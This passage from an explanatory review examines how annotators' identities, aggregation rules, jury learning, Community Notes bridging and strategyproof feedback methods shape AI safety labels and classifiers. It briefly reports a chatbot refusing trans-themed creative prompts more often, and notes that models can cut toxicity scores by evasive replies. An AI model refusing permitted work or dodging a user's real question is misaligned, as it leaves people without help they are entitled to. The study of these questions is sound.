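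These results do show that a small model can partly learn how an affected community rates posts. Given how often the two groups disagreed, outgroup labels would have scored about 72.5% by this measure, slightly less than the classifier. A forum that wanted to follow its members' judgement could use such a tool. But if the researchers had tested against outgroup labels instead, the classifier trained on those labels would probably have scored higher.

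Tests whose correct answers come from another source avoid this circularity. Suvarna and colleagues ran three, including one based on Facebook's moderation policies and one on groups that their own data did not cover. The average F1 score rose from 64.7 for the original Llama model to 68.0 for the trained one, which is modest evidence that the training helped more generally. They did not report how the version trained on outgroup labels did on these tests, so the gain may come from the extra training rather than from the use of ingroup labels.

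### Training models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the choice of raters changes what a model writes, rather than how a classifier sorts text. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many of them were bad.

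The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small models on different groups' ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Unlike the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, it doesn't need a separate reward model. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings.

| Comparison | Quality measured | Difference in the models' answers |
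|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
| White people's ratings instead of Black people's | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |

All three differences, which are in percentage points, were statistically significant, so the choice of raters does affect the finished model. But it mattered much less than the training itself. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings.

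These results don't show that women or White people gave better ratings. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did. If they were already fairly satisfied, their ratings would have changed the models less because their threshold was different, not because their ratings were worse. There is also no sign that women shared knowledge that men lacked, since women agreed with one another about toxicity as much as men did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for both).

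The results also depend on GPT-4o-mini, which scored the trained models and matched human experts' scores 85% of the time. If its toxicity scores happen to be closer to women's ratings than to men's, models trained on women's ratings will look better for that reason alone. The ModelCitizens test has the same circularity, because it also treats a commercial model's judgments as the correct answers.

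Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer, partly from comparing ways to handle disagreement among raters. Using every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, averaging the ratings for each answer by 22.9, and taking the majority's rating by 15.8. Training only on answers that all the raters scored alike reduced it by just 3.9. Some of that gap must come from the amount of data, because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so the last method discarded most of them. Averaging and majority vote make a better comparison, since both give one rating per answer, and the difference between them suggests that the outvoted ratings contained something useful.

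None of these experiments measured over-refusal. The researchers scored the trained models only for toxicity and emotional awareness, although participants had also rated helpfulness. A model can lower its toxicity score by saying less, but a polite, warm reply that avoids the subject would not help a woman who asks about sexual harassment at work.

### Where people come in when models do the labelling

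Training directly on a community's ratings takes a lot of ratings, and developers increasingly get ratings from models. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes how developers can also use human ratings to check and improve a model they have aligned with written guidelines. Community members can then help write the guidelines, supply examples or audit the results without labelling most of the data.

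*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of German TikTok comments, shows why developers find model labels attractive. Crowd workers produced 3,800 training labels for about $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28. Classifiers trained on the larger set did considerably better on a test with human labels. The crowd workers qualified through their German and a trial task, so even that test did not draw specifically on immigrants' experience.

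Rules have even more influence in such a system. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the same guidelines, word for word, that they had written for the crowd workers. These asked separately whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays them negatively. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 comments anti-immigrant with these guidelines, and 7,847 when the researchers asked for a single overall judgement instead. An immigrant who spent an afternoon helping to word the questions could therefore have changed more labels than she could write herself in weeks.

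A badly worded rule would spread just as fast. The other versions tended to flag too many comments about border control and economic competition. If the affected community writes a rule that covers its opponents' opinions, a model will apply it to every comment, even where a human annotator might hesitate.

Examples can show a model what a rule means. Leitner and colleagues stored labelled videos for Llama 3 to use as examples, and *Pluralis* used its local raters' labels to build an automated judge for the rest of its data. Examples are a good way to teach a model coded phrases and reclaimed words, but they also pass on the labellers' conventions and mistakes, so they need to be chosen as carefully as the rules are worded.

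The third job is auditing. For *SEA-Guard* (2026), Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues built a safety filter for South-East Asia. Language models wrote the guidelines, the users' requests and the answers, then labelled everything. Each label was the average of ten judgements by a model on a five-step scale from safe to harmful. This produced 870,000 examples in each of eight languages. On a benchmark of culturally sensitive material from the region, the largest version of the filter beat the existing filters.

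People first saw the finished data when 32 native speakers checked 100 examples each, about one example in 2,200. They rated 79.5% as high quality and another 12.3% as correctly labelled but less well written. The remaining 8.2% were poor in both writing and labelling.

An average like that can hide a serious problem in one language. Tasawong and colleagues note that most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the models had mixed in Thai and English. If the auditors were evenly divided among the languages, more than 130 of the 400 Burmese examples were bad, or about a third. The team might not have found this problem without Burmese speakers. But the models had already written hundreds of thousands of Burmese examples by then, and the auditors only rated the examples' quality. They had no say in what should count as harmful in Myanmar.

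Audits can also look for unnecessary refusals. In a small trial, Ungless and colleagues gave five chatbots 972 creative writing prompts about trans, nonbinary and cisgender people. Only ChatGPT refused significantly more often when the prompt was about a transgender person. Another model, Gemini Pro, sorted the answers, and people checked about 2% of its labels. Counting refusals doesn't require first-hand experience, but the community contributed by telling the researchers that refusals were worth counting.

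## How can a project use affected people's knowledge and check their interests?

When affected people label a post differently from outsiders, they may know more, have a lower threshold for calling something harmful, be loyal to their side or be trying to sway the result. A developer would want to use their knowledge, debate the threshold openly and limit the influence of loyalty and attempts to sway the result. Every method of doing this has drawbacks, and researchers can partly predict how each might fail.

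### Asking three questions instead of one

Suppose regulars on a forum use "doctors and engineers" to sneer at refugees, implying that refugees lie about their qualifications. Somebody posts, "Another boatload of doctors and engineers has landed." If a developer asks annotators whether this is harmful, the annotators have to settle several questions at once: what the post means, whom it would hurt and how badly, and what an AI model should do about it, for example if a user asks a chatbot for ten more jokes like it.

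Separate questions would avoid the projection problem, in which people who understand a text the same way still give it different labels. *Directed Social Regard* (Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for sentiment. Its software finds each person or thing a message mentions and scores the writer's attitude to it on three scales: opposed or supported, harmful or helpful, victimised or aided. For "How can they do this to the children??", it scores "they" as opposed and harmful, and "children" as supported and victimised. However, the scales describe only the writer's view, not what a platform or chatbot should do.

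A project could give the most weight to affected people's judgments about what content means and how it causes harm, and let a wider group decide what the model should do.

The case for giving refugees' answers extra weight is strongest when the question is what a phrase means. Refugees who read the forum probably know the phrase, and anyone can check their explanation against other posts by the forum's regulars. The extra weight is fairly safe because a false explanation is easy to expose.

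On harm, refugees can say how the post affects them, while outsiders have to guess. But nobody can check an answer to "how badly?" in the same way, and someone who wants the post removed can exaggerate. Either decision may also cause harm. For example, a chatbot that avoids the subject of refugees' qualifications would fail a Syrian surgeon who wants to know how to get her degree recognised. It seems better to treat affected people's answers about harm as important testimony than as the final word.

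What the model should do also depends on how much people value free expression, how useful the model should be and what it is for. People who would lose from a refusal therefore have a fair claim to a say. But a wider group can outvote the people at risk. It could accept everything refugees say about the sneer and still leave it up, which would look to the refugees like consultation without power. Reserving seats for refugees would help, as would requiring the group to publish its reasons, so that readers could see whether it disputed the facts or tolerated more harm.

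Separate questions won't stop annotators from choosing answers to get the outcome they want. If a filter removes every post with a severity rating of 4 or more, an annotator who wants a post removed only has to rate it 4. Rizvi and colleagues made this harder by hiding the formula that combined their annotators' answers. Having different people decide what the model should do would help more, but it would cost more.

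### Three posts and three rules

Developers also have to choose an aggregation rule, which turns several annotators' labels into one. In this invented example, three refugees and three other people vote on whether a platform should remove each of three posts.

- Post A: "Another boatload of doctors and engineers has landed."
- Post B, by a refugee: "We refugees can smell free wifi from two borders away."
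- Post C: "No benefits for refugees until they've worked here for five years."

| Post | Refugees who flag it | Others who flag it | Overall majority (4 of 6) | Majority of refugees | Majority of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| B | 0 | 3 | Keep (tied vote) | Keep | Keep |
| C | 2 | 2 | Remove | Remove | Remove |

The choice of rule changes the outcome only for post A. If the platform requires a majority of both groups to remove a post, the sneer stays up because two of the three outsiders missed it, and refugees have to keep reading it. But a sincere complaint about housing that refugees resented could get the same votes. The other two rules would then remove a legitimate opinion, and the error would harm its writer. The developer can't tell from the votes alone which kind of post it is.

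Post B stays up under the overall majority rule only because the platform keeps posts when the vote is tied. If the platform removed tied posts, it would take down a refugee's joke that no refugee on the panel objected to.

All three rules remove post C, although a third of each group would keep it. The post is an opinion about policy, so this mistake harms people who want to argue for the policy. Changing the aggregation rule wouldn't help them, but a codebook that separated policy opinions from abuse might.

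The overall majority rule works well on post A because half the panel are refugees. Most panels would have far fewer refugees. If a panel had one refugee and five other people, and each group voted at the same rates as before, post A, the sneer, would get about 2.7 flags out of six and stay up, while post B, the refugee's joke, would get five and come down.

The best rule for combining labels depends on whom the filter will affect. For a filter on refugees' own forum, a majority vote among refugee labellers seems right. On a platform for everyone, requiring refugees and other labellers to agree that a post is harmful protects speakers from one group's interests, but it leaves up insults that only refugees recognise.

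### Choosing a jury

A developer who has kept each annotator's labels can use different mixes of people. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that Giorgi and colleagues later applied to stigma towards people who use drugs. A model predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, and the developer decides who should fill a jury's 12 seats, for example by giving four of them to Black women. The software fills the seats with annotators who fit and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries of the same composition and takes the median result. A comment counts as toxic if that result is 1 or more on a scale from 0 to 4.

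The developer can change the jury's makeup to suit the subject, for example by giving six seats to women whenever a post mentions #MeToo. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors.

The jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were wrong by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. The standard classifier did particularly badly for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for jury learning. A version of the model given annotators' groups but not their individual identities had an average error of 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for only about a third of the overall improvement, and individual identity accounted for the rest.

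Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 who gave usable answers chose almost three times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset would have supplied. Ten said they had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. The moderators' juries reached a different verdict from the standard classifier on 13.6% of comments, and annotators had tended to disagree more about these comments than about the rest.

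This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Some of them may not have come from the choice of jurors, since the researchers compared two different models. A fairer comparison would have used jury learning both times, once with the moderators' juries and once with the dataset's original mix of annotators.

The main advantage of jury learning is that it makes the developer choose openly whose judgement counts. But Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the developer could still leave out a relevant group or pick racist jurors, so they recommend publishing each jury's composition for other people to challenge. They also warn that the method needs sensitive information about annotators, which an attacker might recover, and that the model may misrepresent minority views. Because the jurors are simulated, they can't discuss a post, so an annotator who would recognise "doctors and engineers"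 can't explain the phrase to the other 11.

Averaging the ratings gives strong feelings more influence than a vote would. If four jurors rate a comment 2 and the other eight rate it 0, the average is 0.67 and the comment passes. If the same four rate it 4, the average is 1.33 and it counts as toxic. This can protect a minority whom a comment hurts badly, but it also rewards annotators who exaggerate.

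### Requiring agreement between opponents

Bridging means giving more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is in Community Notes, where users of X (formerly Twitter) rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). As Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain, the basic model predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

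Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and i_u is how generous the rater is. The software places every rater (f_u) and every note (f_n) on a line, based only on who has agreed with whom. Most of the disagreement along this line seems to be between left and right. The remaining term, i_n, is how helpful the note seems after allowing for people's tendency to favour their own side. The software's basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is at least about 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

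For example, suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone, and raters sit at either +1 or −1 on the line. If both sides rate a note 1, then i_n is 0.7 and the note appears. If the +1 side rates it 1 and the other side rates it 0, then i_n is only 0.2 and it doesn't. If we ignore a correction for notes and raters with few ratings, i_n would still be 0.2 with nine raters in ten on the +1 side, so one side can't get a note published by outnumbering the other.

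Bridging is a good defence against loyalty, but the evidence that it produces better notes is weak. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared notes from before and after February 2022, when Twitter replaced majority voting with bridging. Raters, including those active in both periods, became less clearly divided into two camps. Bridging also gave fewer notes a final status than majority voting would have. Ten independent evaluators scored 160 notes, and the average rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .155). Other changes at Twitter may also have affected the results.

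Raters may appear less divided because some have stopped giving their own views. From September 2022, new contributors had to show that their ratings matched the eventual outcomes before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. They think some raters had begun to predict the majority's verdict instead of giving their own. A developer who screens annotators for agreement with others, or pays them for it, could have the same problem, and affected annotators would have the most reason to hide their views.

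### How bridging can bury a harm

Suppose somebody writes a note under post A to explain the sneer. Of 1,000 raters, half are on the left, half are on the right, and 40 are refugees, spread evenly between the two sides. The refugees rate the note 1. Everyone else thinks the post is a compliment and rates the note 0. The average is 0.04 on both sides, so with the same baseline as before, i_n is −0.26. The software detects no dispute between left and right, only that hardly anyone values the note. The score is low enough for the software to class the note as unhelpful, which could also count against the refugees who supported it.

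Modelling more kinds of disagreement might not help. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. In a separate test on newer data, adding this second line reduced prediction error by 6%, but adding a third reduced it by only 0.3%. A view that 4% of raters hold about a few posts could be essential for judging those posts even if adding it to the model barely changed the average error. There would then be no statistical reason to add it.

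A single left–right line can also hide disagreement that the second line shows. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. They also wouldn't be published under the current rule even if the model used both lines. X would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which would be stricter than now, or across either one, which would be more lenient.

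Other researchers also think bridging misses too much. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, suggests that bridging may neglect verifiable but contested claims. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* (Jude and Matamoros-Fernández, 2025) criticises the whole model as ill-equipped for its task. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Jude and Matamoros-Fernández as suggesting that harms few people recognise may never get a note.

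Bridging can also reward a shared prejudice. *Bridging Systems* (2023), which argues for the approach, warns that some people on the left and right probably share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. If a developer used bridging to choose a chatbot's answers, it could favor a demeaning answer about that minority because people on both sides liked it.

For these reasons, bridging seems better suited to deciding how a general chatbot should handle a political dispute than to working out what a phrase means. An answer on refugee benefits that both supporters and opponents consider fair is worth having, but whether "doctors and engineers" is a sneer doesn't depend on how many people on each side recognize it as one.

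### Annotators who try to steer the result

Bridging is less effective against people who mark down good notes on purpose. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published software on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the system published none of them. It filters out raters who often disagree with the outcome, but these raters had already changed the outcome, so the filter didn't catch them. Over 40% of helpful notes went unpublished even in realistic simulations where every rater was honest.

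The real system also depends heavily on its most active users. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active are more politically polarised than the rest. In their simulations, removing a few of these raters changed which notes appeared. An annotation project can prevent this by limiting how many items each person labels.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements can be predicted from the note being rated and the rater's usual leanings. A refugee who regularly disagrees with the majority would keep her influence as long as she was consistent. In tests on Community Notes data, this method predicted new ratings better than the existing system did. But a partisan who always votes for his own side is also consistent, so the method is better at detecting careless raters than partisan ones.

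A more ambitious idea is to design the training method so that no labeller can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods "strategyproof" and proves that some existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

One of their examples has two labellers and two possible answers. Suppose the first labeller cares only about gentleness and the second only about information. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on gentleness and 0 on information. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first pretends to dislike information as much as the second likes it, their views on information cancel out, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeller gains 0.25 and the second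 loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that gives labellers no incentive to misreport their preferences, will sometimes achieve no more than 1/*k* of the benefit that the best model would give a group of *k* labellers. For a team of 40, about the size of the one that trained InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. The proof relies on a voting theorem, under which a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options.

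These are worst cases. A contractor who labels a few thousand answers would struggle to predict how any one label will change a chatbot, and may not care. The risk is greater when an organised group supplies many of the annotators and wants a particular result.

The researchers also propose a compromise that gives up less, based on the median, or middle value. If five labellers rate a post's harm as 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the mean and median are both 2. If the last labeller exaggerates and answers 5, the mean rises to 2.4 but the median stays at 2. The full method estimates how much each labeller values different qualities, takes the median for each quality and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Labellers then have little to gain by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the number of labellers and the amount of data from each grow.

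This guarantee holds only if a developer can adjust each quality of the model without affecting the others. It would fail if making a chatbot more cautious also made it less informative, which often seems likely. Taking the median can also discard an honest minority's ratings. If two refugees rate a post 4 and three outsiders who miss the sneer rate it 0, the median is 0. The developer could take the median among refugees first. That would stop a single refugee from exaggerating, but not a majority of them.

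### Simpler checks

Most projects will rely on simpler measures, such as putting people with different interests on the same panel. For a slogan such as "From the river to the sea", the panel would include both Jewish and Palestinian annotators. The developer can then see where the two groups disagree, although with three people in each group, many of the differences will be due to chance.

Panel members can also discuss their labels. In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), seven American annotators helped refine the definitions of qualities such as compassion and moral outrage, then labelled 11,973 comments over ten weeks, with weekly group meetings. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was on average 0.248 higher than that of crowd workers on an earlier dataset, but this wasn't a controlled test, since the two projects used different people and comments.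 The panel was also expensive, with basic pay of about $20,000 if all seven worked their full hours, not counting the researchers' time.

None of the seven described themselves as politically centrist or right-wing, and one said it was "very difficult to remain unbiased" about far-right politics. Discussion in such a group can produce agreement without anyone challenging their shared bias. It would be safer to have annotators label alone first, then discuss and label again, and to keep both sets of labels. The developer could then see whether annotators changed their minds after learning a fact, such as what a phrase means, or just moved towards the majority.

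Short written reasons help with this. "Regulars here use this phrase to call refugees liars" is a claim someone can check, whereas "people shouldn't talk like this" is a statement about the threshold. Writing reasons takes time, though, and may discourage people from flagging anything. Annotators can also make up a respectable reason for a partisan label. Munir and colleagues asked all their participants to explain their ratings, so their study can't show whether doing so improved the ratings.

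Showing annotators some items twice, several weeks apart, reveals who labels inconsistently, as it did for AUTALIC, the dataset of anti-autistic language. Neither this check nor the weighting that Alimohammadi and colleagues propose will identify someone who consistently favors one side. Repeating an item with the sides swapped is a better test for that bias, except for posts with reclaimed slurs.

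Annotators can also disclose relevant affiliations, such as a job at the company whose model they are judging or membership of a group campaigning for a law that the posts discuss. Disclosure doesn't correct a label, but it helps the developer decide which labels to compare and when an annotator should sit out. It is best to ask after the labelling, as ViClaim did. The questions should cover specific interests, such as jobs and memberships, because being a refugee is not in itself a conflict of interest.

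Finally, developers can publish every annotator's labels instead of only the combined result. Anyone who dislikes the aggregation rule can then apply another, and researchers can look for annotators whose labels favour one side. AUTALIC allows this, but TIDEs, the dataset of transphobic posts, doesn't.

Publishing individual labels reduces annotators' privacy. Replacing names with random codes and describing groups only broadly would protect members of a large panel fairly well. For a team as small as ALTO's, it may be better to share individual labels only with researchers who agree to keep them confidential.
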